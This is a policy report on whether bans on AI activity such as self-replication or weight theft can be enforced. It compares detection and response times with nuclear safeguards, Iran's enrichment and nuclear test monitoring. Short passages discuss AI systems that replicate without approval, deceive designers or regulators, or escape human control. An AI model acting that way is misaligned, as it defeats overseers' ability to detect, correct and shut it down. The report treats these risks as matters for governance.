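# Time to Detection and Time to Irreversible Harm in Prohibitions on AI Activity

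## The question and the terms it needs

Scientists, campaigners and some governments want to forbid certain AI activities outright, such as building systems that can copy themselves without permission. The usual way to enforce such a prohibition is to punish people who break it. This can protect everyone else if someone discovers the breach early enough to stop or contain it, or if the would-be violator foresees the penalty and never starts. (A "breach" is any act that a prohibition forbids, deliberate or accidental.) How well this works for AI depends largely on how long it takes to detect a breach and how long the breach takes to cause irreversible harm.

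A banned nuclear test is comparatively easy to detect and respond to. An underground explosion sends a shock through the rock, and seismic stations in other countries record it. Rival governments then have time to impose sanctions, build up their own forces or resume their own tests, because a single test does not by itself defeat them. The theft of an advanced AI model is harder to detect and reverse. An intruder who copies the model's file leaves the original in place and working, so the owner may learn of the copy weeks later, or never. By then the intruder may have made further copies, and no procedure exists for recalling them.

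That file holds the model's weights, the numbers produced by a computation called a training run. Anyone with the weights and suitable chips can run the model. For the most advanced models, a training run occupies many specialised chips for weeks or months. Laws often single out large runs with a compute threshold, a legal limit on the number of operations in a run. It matters a great deal whether a prohibition targets the training run, which is slow and needs a lot of hardware, or the weights, which a person can copy like any other file.

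Autonomous replication means an AI system obtaining computers and running copies of itself without human approval. As with theft, the weights end up on machines that their owner does not control, but there may be no thief, and the developer may not have intended the replication. This is a problem for any scheme that relies on somebody fearing a penalty.

Deterrence works either by punishment, which threatens a penalty after the act, or by denial, which makes the act unlikely to succeed. The prospect of prison deters burglars by punishment, and a good lock deters them by denial. The lock has to work during the break-in, but a court can convict the burglar two years later, provided that the police can establish who did it (called attribution in security policy) and the burglar is still within reach.

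### The timing condition

Whether anyone can step in before it is too late depends on three durations. Detection time runs from the start of a breach until someone able to respond knows of it. An engineer who spots odd network traffic at midnight, and has no authority to cut the connection, has not yet brought it to an end. Response time runs from detection until a countermeasure takes effect, so it includes the meetings and the court orders. Time to irreversible harm runs from the start of the breach until no available response can restore the earlier position. Intervention can work only if

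detection time + response time < time to irreversible harm.

The response window is the time left for detection, which equals the time to irreversible harm minus the response time. Nuclear inspectors have long used a similar rule that ties detection to the time it takes to build a bomb.

Suppose a treaty forbids training runs above some compute threshold, and a company starts one anyway. The run needs 120 days, and (ignoring the uses of a half-trained model) nobody gains anything from it until it ends. Inspectors notice the electricity consumption on day 30 and need another 20 days to obtain an order and switch off the chips, so they finish on day 50. The response window is 100 days and they use 30 of it, so the case passes.

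In a second invented case, an intruder copies a model's weights out of a data centre and within 48 hours has spread them to more machines, in several countries, than anyone could track down. The company would need 24 hours to find and seize the first machine, which leaves a response window of 24 hours. It discovers the copying on day 40, so the condition fails by more than a month.

Better monitoring could prevent the harm in that second case, since an alarm after 10 hours would bring the total to 34 hours, less than the 48 available. But if the seizure took 60 hours instead of 24, the response window would be minus 12 hours, and even an alarm at the moment of the theft would come too late. Spending on faster detection would not help unless the response also became faster.

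An average detection time can be badly misleading, because a deliberate violator chooses when and how to act. If inspectors come every March, a violator can start in April and have almost a year before the next inspection. The periods being compared also all start with the breach, and lawyers decide what counts as the breach. A rule against using a stolen model may leave inspectors only moments between the breach and the harm, while a rule against an earlier step that the violator cannot skip may give the same inspectors months.

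The condition is about stopping a breach, and a ban that fails it may still deter. The prospect of conviction can deter burglary even when the conviction comes long after the goods are gone. But if detection comes too late to interrupt a breach, the ban depends entirely on the violator believing that a penalty will follow and that it will hurt.

### Three meanings of "irreversible"

People who write about AI risk use the word "irreversible" freely, and it can mean at least three things.

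"Irreversible" can mean that nobody can undo the act. Nearly every act is irreversible in this sense, including copying a file and exploding a bomb in a test shaft, so we can infer very little from this alone about whether a prohibition will work.

Irreversible harm can mean damage that nobody can repair. Death is the clearest example, and a population of AI copies that keeps running on machines nobody can find and clear might be another. A prohibited act can happen without causing such damage. For example, if the owner of a stolen file recovers the only copy before anyone has used it, the theft still happened, but it may have done almost no damage.

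Harm can also be irreversible in the sense that nobody can restore the balance of power. A state that steals a rival's best model may injure no one, but it gains a capability that the rival had counted on holding alone. Sometimes the rival can recover its position without undoing the theft, for instance by building a better model, but sometimes the advantage helps the state gain further advantages and the gap keeps widening. Loss of human control over AI would be the extreme case, because the party that gained power would not be a rival government that anyone could bargain with.

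A single breach therefore has three times to irreversible harm, and they can differ enormously. When weights are stolen, the act cannot be undone once the copy exists, the damage begins only when someone uses the model, and the balance of power may take months to shift or may never shift. Combining the speed of the copying with the severity of the loss of control in one argument confuses two of these meanings. This report keeps all three separate from here on.

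### Prohibitions on the table

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between scientists from China and the West, produced an early list of proposed prohibitions in Beijing in March 2024. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) names five "red lines": autonomous replication or improvement, power seeking, assisting weapon development, cyberattacks, and deception. The replication clause prohibits any system that can copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, so a developer breaches it by building such a system, possibly long before any copy escapes. The deception clause covers systems that can consistently mislead their designers or regulators about whether they are likely to cross the other four lines, which would make breaches of those lines take longer to detect.

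The IDAIS signatories rely mostly on enforcement measures that apply before any breach. They want governments to register models and training runs above certain compute or capability thresholds, and to let countries into global markets only if an international audit finds their rules up to standard. Developers would have to show that their systems will not cross the lines.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* followed on 22 September 2025, during the UN General Assembly. It urged governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, "with robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. Two non-profit organisations, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, run the campaign, and more than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations had supported it by mid-2026. The organisers endorse no particular list, but their examples include a ban on systems that can replicate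 without authorisation and a "termination principle", which would forbid developing any system that people could not immediately shut down after losing control of it. In the terms above, that principle requires a response time close to zero. The organisers also expect national regulators to license advanced systems and impose "severe penalties for violations", with an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency to check compliance. Neither they nor the Beijing signatories specify how quickly a breach would have to be detected.

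Governments have not reached the agreement. They came closest in September 2026, when leaders including Germany's chancellor and Canada's prime minister signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the office of Finland's president published. The leaders asked for mandatory testing before release, shared reporting of serious incidents, and exploration of an international institution that could set standards and enable verification, but they did not prohibit anything. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted signatories from 21 countries and the European Commission, and noted that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed.

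The United States has not signed, and President Trump told the General Assembly that month that his country "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). The United States and China did agree to a narrow deal on AI incidents, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). In November OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed President Macron's Paris Call and promised shutdown mechanisms. CeSIA, which helps run the red lines campaign, complained that the text is too weak, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*.

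On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to "begin discussions" on a framework for managing AI risk, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reports that he wanted the framework within a year. At the international level, prohibitions on AI activity are therefore still mostly proposals, and their drafters can still choose which acts to forbid and at what stage.

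### The claim that penalties cannot deter

For high-stakes AI systems, penalties alone "might not be sufficient" to enforce such rules, according to a March 2025 World Economic Forum article by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and eight co-authors. The article, *AI red lines*, separates unacceptable uses of AI by people from unacceptable behaviours of AI systems. Russell and his co-authors wrote that rules on use would typically work through penalties after a violation, as other rules on human conduct do. Rules on behaviour might combine penalties with requirements that apply beforehand, such as licensing or a documented safety case, depending on how severe the harm is and how feasible it is to prevent.

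This report tests a much stronger claim, which appeared later in 2025 on OECD.AI, the AI policy site of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* accepts that fines, prosecution and liability can deal with some kinds of harm, but says such penalties "cannot deter behaviours that lead to irreversible loss of human control". The article carries a disclaimer that its opinions are not necessarily the OECD's.

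The article makes this claim in one sentence and offers no argument for it. The "behaviours" are those of AI systems, so on the most literal reading the claim is true but not very interesting, since nobody proposes to fine a piece of software. Penalties fall on developers and on the people who run the systems. The reading that matters for policy is that no threatened penalty would make those people careful enough, which is far from obvious. An executive who faces prison for releasing a system that can replicate has a reason to test it first, whatever would happen after an escape.

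There are still reasons to doubt that penalties would deter developers. A developer who sincerely believes a system is safe will not feel threatened by a penalty for unsafe systems. One who expects to gain a decisive advantage may decide it is worth the penalty. If control has been permanently lost, there may be no court left to impose the sentence, and a developer can foresee this. Earlier detection could help with the last of these problems, but only very slightly with the first.

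Governments can rely on deterrence even when the act they want to prevent is irreversible. For decades, they have used the threat of retaliation to deter nuclear first use, which nobody could undo.

As an alternative, *AI governance through global red lines* recommends that developers be required to show with high confidence, before deployment, that a system will not cross a red line. Its answer to whether the makers of today's large language models could do this is "probably they cannot". If it is right about that and about penalties, a prohibition on such behaviours would, for now, have to keep those systems out of use altogether, and somebody would have to notice in time when a developer used one anyway.

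## How nuclear safeguards tie detection time to the time needed to build a bomb

Since the 1970s, nuclear inspectors have had to decide what it means to detect a breach "in time". The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not turn civil nuclear material into bombs. All but five members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty have promised not to do this. The agency calls its inspections, accounts and cameras "safeguards". Its main concern is diversion, which means removing nuclear material from peaceful use to make a bomb, or for a purpose that the state will not explain.

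The agency's standard agreement with these countries, which dates from 1972, gives safeguards two aims: the "timely detection" of diversion of significant quantities of material, and "deterrence of such diversion by the risk of early detection". The agreement doesn't define "timely" or "significant" in numbers. A group of outside experts proposed numbers in 1977, and the agency accepted them as provisional guidelines for planning inspections (Cochran 2005, *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*).

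### Putting a number on "timely"

The calculation starts with a significant quantity, which is roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make a bomb, after allowing for losses in manufacture. The IAEA safeguards glossary (2022) sets it at 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Uranium-235 is the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. It makes up about 0.7% of natural uranium, 4 or 5% of typical reactor fuel, at least 20% of highly enriched uranium, and about 90% of weapons-grade uranium.

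Inspectors then need the conversion time, which is how long a state would take to turn diverted material into the finished metal parts of a bomb. The estimate assumes that the state already has the factories, has practised on substitute metals, and has built and tested everything else in the bomb. It excludes the time needed to move the material from the store to the factory and to assemble the finished bomb.

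Conversion time in turn determines how often to inspect. The 2001 edition of the glossary, which Cochran reprints, gave a detection goal for each kind of material. These are the goals beside the conversion times in the 2022 edition:

| Material | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, as oxides or other compounds, or in fresh mixed fuel | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
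| The same, in irradiated (used) fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

In the last two rows, the detection goal equals the slowest conversion time, so a state that worked faster would finish before the goal's deadline. In the first two rows, even the slowest state would finish before it. For example, suppose inspectors count a store of plutonium metal on 1 March and the state empties it that night. The bomb parts would be ready between 8 and 11 March, but the inspectors would not return until 1 April.

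The agency has also changed its definition of "detection time". In its 2001 glossary, this was the longest time that may pass between a diversion and its discovery, and it was supposed to roughly equal the conversion time. In the 2022 edition, it is the time available for detecting a step towards a bomb, for example from the diversion to the end of the path. Inspectors could fail the 2001 standard by detecting a diversion too late, but their speed does not affect the 2022 figure, which describes the state's route to a bomb. The 2022 figure is therefore an estimate of the time to irreversible harm, if the harm in question is a state with a bomb.

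Neither version shortens the detection time to allow for a response. If an inspector discovered a diversion on the last day that the 2001 definition allowed, the diverted material would already have been made into bomb parts.

### Too slow for the bomb and too fast for diplomacy

Cochran, a nuclear physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, checked the shortest conversion time, seven to ten days starting from metal, against the making of the Hiroshima bomb. He estimated that the enrichment plant at Oak Ridge had not produced enough uranium for the bomb before 14 July 1945. The last finished parts left New Mexico by air on 26 July. Shipping the metal from Oak Ridge took about two days, so Los Alamos must have made the last parts in nine days or less. A modern state starting from metal could plausibly do the same, so seven to ten days is a fair estimate.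 Cochran therefore called the one-month detection goal "puzzling". The agency did not always meet even that goal, because it lacked money and member countries resisted more frequent visits.

His more damaging objection is that inspectors whose detection time exactly matched the conversion time would still be too late. Both periods are "far too short to allow time for diplomatic pressure", or even for the agency's staff to write a report for its Board of Governors and the board to report to the UN Security Council. If reporting and diplomacy together took 60 days (an invented and optimistic figure), a conversion time of 10 days would leave a response window of minus 50 days.

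Cochran concluded that countries without nuclear weapons should not hold a significant quantity of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, or run the plants that make these materials. He also thought the agency's significant quantities were about eight times too large. If so, a state could take enough plutonium for a bomb by taking much less than 8 kg, and inspectors looking for the loss of 8 kg might not notice.

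### When an inspection does not find the loss

A detection goal of one month assumes that the monthly inspection works. That assumption is reasonable for metal in a sealed vault, where inspectors can count items. At plants that handle plutonium as liquid and powder, some of it sticks to the pipes, and the measured amount never exactly matches the records.

The agency's expert advisers recommended at least a 90 to 95% chance of detecting a diversion, with false alarms less than 5% of the time. Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014), in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*, report that the agency has acknowledged it cannot meet this standard for a single significant quantity. Their example is a large reprocessing plant that extracts about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year from 800 tonnes of used fuel. A measurement uncertainty of 1% comes to about 80 kg, or ten bombs' worth. A loss would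 have to reach 246 kg, more than thirty significant quantities, before inspectors could be 95% sure of noticing it without raising too many false alarms.

More frequent counts would reduce the problem, because less material passes through between them. Kuperman and colleagues cite a 1990 calculation that weekly counts could reveal the sudden loss of a single significant quantity. But a full count of a large plant takes about a week, so weekly counts would leave no time to run the plant. Making the alarm more sensitive would produce more false alarms, and operators who get too many may ignore them or switch the system off.

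At such a plant, detecting a small diversion could therefore take much longer than a month, and inspectors might never detect it from the accounts alone. They also use seals and cameras, but these cannot cover every pipe and valve.

### Centrifuge plants

Low-enriched uranium, the ordinary fuel of nuclear power stations, has the longest conversion times in the table. A state would first have to enrich it further, and the agency allows 3 to 12 months for the whole process. That estimate could be much too long for a state with a large modern enrichment plant.

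These plants feed uranium gas through thousands of spinning centrifuges, connected in groups called cascades. Engineers measure enrichment work in separative work units. Goldston, Walker and Glaser (2016) calculate in *Timely Verification at Large-scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants* that, under ideal conditions, producing enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb takes about 5,000 of these units starting from natural uranium, but 1,200 starting from uranium enriched to 5%. An operator who has made reactor fuel has therefore already done, legally, about three-quarters of the work.

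They then calculated what would happen if the operator of a plant that could fuel about 30 large reactors reconnected its cascades so that some enriched the output of others. With a month's production of 5% uranium in store, the plant could make 13 significant quantities of weapons-grade material in three days. A plant one-eighth the size could make 1.7 in the same time. These figures exclude the time needed to reconnect the pipes and let the cascades settle. Turning the product, still a gas, into metal parts would take another one to three weeks on the agency's figures. Even so, unless reconnecting the pipes took months, the state would finish well within the three-month minimum, and the old goal of one year would be far too long.

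Walker and Goldston (2017), in *Timely Verification at Large-Scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants*, simulated such misuse step by step and found that detecting it in time at large modern plants is difficult with present safeguards. They propose leaving instruments in the plant that report without an inspector present. The 2016 version (Goldston et al.) describes monitors that clip onto the pipes and measure the enrichment of the gas inside, and scales that track the weight of each cylinder. Together these would show if material went missing or part of the plant shut down.

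An operator could explain a shutdown as maintenance. Under an approach that six countries with an interest in the technology agreed on in 1983, inspectors can enter the centrifuge halls within two hours, but they cannot do so every time somebody services a machine. Goldston and colleagues therefore suggest monitoring for the reconnection itself. Cutting into the pipes releases uranium gas, which reacts with moisture in the air to form hydrogen fluoride, and sensors can detect that quickly. This monitoring would need an extremely low false-alarm rate, and it would shorten only the detection time.

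### Near a bomb without breaking a rule

Cochran's complaint was about what happens after a diversion. Albert Wohlstetter, an American nuclear strategist, had argued in his 1970s essay *Spreading the Bomb without Quite Breaking the Rules* that a state could get most of the way to a bomb without diverting anything. Sokolski (2010) reprints the essay in *Reviewing the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*.

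Wohlstetter pointed out that the rules let a country separate plutonium from used fuel and stockpile it, as long as inspectors could count it. He called the result a "Damoclean overhang of countries increasingly near the edge of making bombs". A country could research bomb design while it built up the stock. It could then turn plutonium oxide into metal in no more than a week, in a building of 3,600 square feet that would cost about $1.4 million. Its government could build up the stock for its power stations and decide later whether to make bombs, so it did not need a secret plan.

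If a state may legally hold plutonium, it commits a breach only when it takes the plutonium out of storage, and by then it has done nearly all the slow work of making a bomb. Better inspections would confirm more accurately how much plutonium was there, but the state could still build a bomb just as quickly. Wohlstetter wanted governments to detect another state's approach to a bomb early enough to respond, whether or not that state had broken an agreement. This meant drawing the legal line earlier, to prohibit activities that would leave too little warning.

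He also gave a good reason not to be too alarmed. The novelist and scientist C. P. Snow had said in 1960 that a dozen or more states would need perhaps six years to get nuclear weapons. No such spread followed, because most states that could build a bomb did not want one enough. Alliances protected some of them, and a weapons programme was expensive and risky. A short conversion time shows only what a government could do, and safeguards are partly meant to influence what it chooses to do.

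### The reply from deterrence

The best defence of the agency's numbers is that they are meant to deter diversion. The 1972 agreement refers to deterrence "by the risk of early detection" and does not promise that anyone will arrive in time to recover the material. On this view, a one-month detection goal is tolerable even though a bomb takes ten days to build. A government that expects to be discovered within a month must plan for sanctions, and perhaps an attack, when it has at most a few untested bombs. Inspectors can also visit at random with little notice, so the government cannot count on having the whole month.

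The conversion times also support this reply because they assume that the state has already built and tested everything except the metal parts. For most countries that preparation would take years, and foreign intelligence services might notice it. The agency now uses "acquisition path analysis" to plan its inspections around all the plausible routes to a bomb in each country, so a diversion is only one of several steps it might detect.

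It is hard to say how much deterrence this provides. The IAEA calls the level of deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable", though it expects deterrence to rise as detection improves, and mathematical models of inspection have to assume how much the violator wants to avoid being caught. People inside the system have long disagreed about this. *The Role of Timeliness in IAEA Safeguards* (Jennekens and Lovett, 1989) noted that many member states had come to care more about reassurance that nobody was diverting material than about deterring diversion. Speed matters less for reassurance, because an honest state's material accounts will still balance if they are checked a month later.

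The defence from deterrence depends on what happens after discovery. Sokolski complained in early 2010 that the United States and its allies had neither seriously penalised nor reversed the nuclear misbehaviour of Iran and North Korea, although the agency had found both in clear breach of their obligations. North Korea had by then left the treaty and tested two bombs. A state with a bomb is also more dangerous to punish than one that is ten days away from having it. Late detection can therefore weaken the penalty as well as delay it, so the defence applies best to governments that would lose a great deal from exposure alone.

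### Iran, 2015 to 2026

Governments have argued most about these intervals in the case of Iran. They usually discuss its breakout time, the time it would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Breakout time doesn't include making the uranium into metal parts, so a finished bomb would take longer.

Calculated breakout times depend heavily on what the analyst assumes about the centrifuges. In 2011 several analysts insisted that Iran would need at least 6 to 24 months, and Jones (2011) defended a shorter estimate against them in *Recalibrating Tehran's Nuclear Breakout Capability*. The Obama administration put the figure at two to three months before the nuclear deal of July 2015, and at a year or more under it. The deal lengthened the time by limiting the number of working centrifuges and capping Iran's stock at 300 kg of uranium gas enriched to no more than 3.67%. A year would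 have given inspectors time to report a breach and governments time to argue about it, impose sanctions and then consider force. This margin largely met Cochran's objection, at least for declared plants.

The United States left the deal in May 2018. Iran began to exceed the deal's limits in 2019 and started enriching uranium to 60% in April 2021. Reaching 60% takes about 99% of the work needed to reach weapons grade. In July 2024, US Secretary of State Antony Blinken said breakout time was probably one or two weeks.

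Inspectors easily detected all of this, measuring the growing stock and reporting on it every few months. Yet for four years governments did not agree on a response that would stop the growth. Wohlstetter had described a situation very close to this one, except that Iran was openly exceeding the limits of the deal, which it argued the American withdrawal entitled it to do. The Non-Proliferation Treaty itself sets no ceiling on enrichment.

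EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) cites an IAEA estimate that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60% by 13 June 2025. If all of it was at 60%, it contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. This agrees with a warning by the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, that the stock could be enough for as many as ten bombs (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026).

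On 12 June Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that morning and the visit never happened, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The United States joined the campaign, which lasted 12 days and destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. In July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. That November, Grossi told the board of the IAEA (2025) that inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities but not to the bombed ones. A second war began on 28 February 2026. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that it also included strikes on nuclear facilities.

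The agency's guidelines call for a check on such uranium every month, but by 13 November 2026 the agency had gone 17 months without one. The glossary lists one to three weeks as the time needed to turn a pure uranium compound into bomb parts, so the gap was more than twenty times the longest conversion time. According to Reuters, the agency does not know where the Isfahan plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

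The bombing probably lengthened the time Iran would need to make a nuclear weapon, since the 2024 estimate assumed working centrifuges and most of the known ones are gone. But it also ended the monitoring that would have revealed a new attempt. No outsider can calculate a reliable breakout time, because that would require knowing how much of the stock survived, whether Iran can reach it, and whether Iran has centrifuges elsewhere. Intelligence services may know more than the inspectors, but other governments cannot check their information.

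On 19 November 2026 the United States, Britain, France and Germany pressed Iran at the agency's board to let inspectors back in, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026). They complained that the agency had "lost continuity of knowledge" of the stock, so an inspector who found uranium at Isfahan could not easily tell whether it was all there. The only plant inspectors had visited in the previous quarter was the undamaged power station at Bushehr. Iran's government says it remains committed to its treaty obligations, but its foreign ministry spokesman told reporters to expect no improvement in cooperation while the present situation lasts, according to Xinhua's *Iran says improved cooperation with IAEA unlikely under current circumstances* (2026). Iran has also told the agency that it will not discuss resuming inspections while the American president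 is threatening to bomb the sites again.

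## Why a banned nuclear test can usually be answered afterwards

Inspectors can learn very little about the uranium at Isfahan without going there. A nuclear explosion is much harder to keep from outsiders.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits every nuclear explosion, however small. It has never entered into force, because nine of the 44 countries that must ratify it have not, including the United States and China. But the organisation set up to run it, the CTBTO in Vienna, already operates a worldwide monitoring network, and by February 2026 it had certified 307 of 337 planned facilities.

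### From the explosion to a finding

North Korea exploded its fourth nuclear device at 01:30 UTC on 6 January 2016. CTBTO's *2016 DPRK Announced Nuclear Test* gives an unusually full timetable of what the network found and when:

| Time since the explosion | What the network had found |
|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 27 seismic stations, one of them in Bolivia, had registered the event automatically |
| About 1 hour | Member states had the first automatic analysis |
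| 2 to 6 hours | Member states had more refined automatic analyses |
| The next day | Analysts had identified a man-made explosion and located it to within 214 square kilometres |
| 9 weeks | The network had no conclusive radioactive evidence |

Seismologists can often tell an explosion from an earthquake by the pattern of the waves, but a large chemical explosion shakes the ground in much the same way as a nuclear one. To prove that an explosion was nuclear, they need radioactive material, usually xenon, a gas produced by fission. Xenon can seep up through the rock, but the wind then has to carry it to a monitoring station. This takes days to several weeks, according to *Current topics*, a page from Australia's foreign ministry.

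Xenon from a nuclear test sometimes never reaches a monitoring station. Two weeks after North Korea's first test, in October 2006, a station 7,500 km away at Yellowknife, Canada, detected traces of it (CTBTO, *Detecting Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions*). The network found none after the second test, in 2009. Fifty-five days after the third test, which took place in February 2013, a station in Japan detected two xenon isotopes in a ratio consistent with the date of the explosion, though CTBTO had not yet ruled out nuclear reactors as the source when it announced the finding (CTBTO 2013). Detection becomes less likely over time because the isotopes decay.

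Detection time therefore depends on how much a government needs to know before it acts. It can know within a day that there was a large explosion at a known test site, but it may need two months to confirm that the explosion was nuclear, or may never confirm it. The missing xenon hardly mattered with North Korea, which announced its tests, but it would matter a great deal if a government denied testing. The treaty allows inspectors to visit the site in such a case, but only once it is in force.

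### From one explosion to weapons in service

Rivals fear the better weapons that may follow a nuclear test, but these usually take time to field. Engineers have to make a new warhead small and sturdy enough for the missile that will carry it, and factories then have to produce it in numbers. China exploded its first device in October 1964 and took two more years to fire a nuclear warhead on a missile. The United States moved faster in 1945, testing its plutonium bomb on 16 July and dropping another of the same design on Nagasaki 24 days later. But it was at war, had the second bomb almost ready, and could deliver it in an ordinary bomber against a country with no nuclear weapons.

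A rival that already has nuclear weapons keeps them throughout this period, and it can use those months or years to test its own designs, build more weapons or make its existing ones harder to destroy. The response window after a test is therefore usually long, at least between countries that both have arsenals.

American officials have used this reasoning to defend arms control treaties that they could not verify perfectly. When the Carter administration sought support for SALT II, a treaty limiting American and Soviet missiles, it conceded in a report that some cheating might go undetected. According to the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, the administration maintained that any violation large enough to change the nuclear balance would be detected in time for a response. The United States could then build more weapons or abandon the treaty.

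### Iklé's four consequences

Fred Iklé, an analyst at the American research institute RAND, had studied such responses two decades earlier in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960). He started from the point that the risk of detection alone may not deter a government, which must also fear that the consequences of being caught will outweigh what it gains by cheating.

He divided those consequences into four kinds. World opinion may turn against the violator. The injured country may react politically, for example by breaking off talks. It may take military measures to "restore the situation that would have existed without an agreement". Or it may take military and political measures that go beyond restoration and leave the violator worse off.

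Restoration, the third of these, is the most useful for judging whether a breach is recoverable. Iklé's baseline is the situation without an agreement, not the situation before the breach. Suppose two countries stop testing and one secretly starts again. The other cannot erase what its rival has learned, but it can run the tests it would have run without the agreement. If it catches up before the rival can turn its lead into a decisive advantage, the breach was recoverable. The response time in the timing condition is then the time it takes to catch up.

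However, restoration is a poor penalty, because the end of the ban hurts only a government that values it. A government that never wanted the ban loses nothing when its rival resumes testing, and may have gained a head start. To deter such a government, the injured country would have to threaten one of the other three consequences.

Iklé had doubts about at least two of them. According to the summary in Roberts (2001) of his *Foreign Affairs* article (Iklé (1961), *After Detection—What?*), Iklé saw a role for economic and political sanctions, but expected them to work better on cautious violators than on adventurous ones. He thought sanctions would be hard to keep up, because the injured country might not want to jeopardise other long-term policies over "an accomplished evasion". He was especially sceptical that anyone could turn world opinion around quickly.

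### The Soviet tests of 1961

A case arose within months of the article's publication. The United States and the Soviet Union had stopped testing in 1958 while they negotiated a permanent ban. The moratorium was voluntary and had no inspections, so ending it broke a promise but did not violate a treaty. On 1 September 1961 the Soviet Union began a series of more than 40 tests over two months, most of them in the atmosphere. The Soviet government had announced beforehand that it would resume testing, so detection took no time.

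President Kennedy authorised underground tests on 5 September 1961, and the first took place ten days later. Tests in the atmosphere took much longer to arrange. He ordered preparations on 2 November and approved the series on 2 March 1962. *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (White House, 1962), his address that evening, explained the decision to Americans. The first explosion followed on 25 April, nearly eight months after the Soviet series began.

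By Kennedy's own account, eight months was soon enough to respond. He said the Soviet tests had not "in and by themselves" given the Soviet Union superiority, but had given its laboratories a mass of data to work through over the next two or three years, in preparation for another series. He warned that further Soviet series, with no Western progress in between, might produce an attack and defence capability strong enough to encourage aggression. If he was right, the harm was at least two years away when the first bomb went off, and the United States restored its position more than a year before that harm could have occurred.

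Kennedy was defending an unpopular decision, so he had a reason to make the Soviet gains sound serious. But judging by the numbers he gave, neither side seems to have been about to win the contest. The Soviet Union had by then conducted 30 tests of about a megaton (a million tons of TNT) or more, and the United States had conducted 20 before the moratorium. He considered American technology in smaller weapons "unmatched".

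Kennedy's main complaint was that the Soviet Union had prepared in secret for "many months" while its diplomats were still negotiating in Geneva. The United States, meanwhile, had let its own test programme run down. Some people suggested a new moratorium, with American laboratories on permanent standby in case the Soviet Union broke it. Kennedy replied that his administration had considered this and found it impossible, because good scientists would not spend years preparing an experiment that might never happen, and large laboratories could not stay alert while waiting for another country to break the agreement.

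This is a serious problem for restoration. The longer a country keeps to a ban, the longer it may need to catch up with a violator, who can also choose the starting date. Kennedy exaggerated when he called standby impossible, though. In 1963 the two countries and Britain signed a treaty that banned all tests except underground ones, and the American military made its support conditional on keeping the ability to resume tests in the atmosphere. The government paid for that readiness for years. (A ban on test preparations would be another remedy.)

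Some of the harm from the Soviet tests could not be undone. Their radioactive fallout stayed in the air and soil, and the American tests held in response added more. Kennedy expected the health effects of the American tests to be very small, but he regretted that they might harm even one more person.

The moratorium failed in 1961 even though the balance of power could be restored afterwards. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had said in 1960 that a country which broke the moratorium could expect others to be "forced to take the same road". He knew what the response would be, but it did not deter his government.

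### The test that China may have held in 2020

The delay was far longer in a recent case, if there was a breach at all. On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had held a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. He also accused China of preparing for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons (DiNanno 2026, *Statement by U.S. Under Secretary of State*). He said it had hidden its activities by decoupling, which means setting off the explosion in a large underground cavity to muffle the shock. He quoted Iklé's 1961 article on the importance of what happens after detection.

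The United States directly accused China of violating the test ban for the first time, according to *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026). China signed the treaty in 1996 but has not ratified it. American officials have since put the yield of the alleged test at about 10 tons (Arms Control Association, *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization*, 2026), less than a thousandth of the Hiroshima bomb's.

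China denied the charge. Its ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, called it "completely groundless" and accused the United States of inventing a pretext to resume its own tests (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *China's Permanent Representative to the UN and Other International Organizations in Vienna*, 2026). As evidence, Li cited a statement by Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, issued on the day of DiNanno's speech. Floyd said that the network had detected no event on the date of the alleged test "consistent with the characteristics of a nuclear weapon test explosion", and that more detailed analysis had not changed this (*Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*, 2026).

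That statement does not support Li's conclusion, because Floyd also said that the network can detect nuclear tests of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and the alleged explosion was about a fiftieth of that size. On 17 February Floyd (2026) added that the network had recorded two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, on the day of the alleged explosion. Both were far below the 500-tonne level, and he said that nobody could establish their cause with confidence from these data alone.

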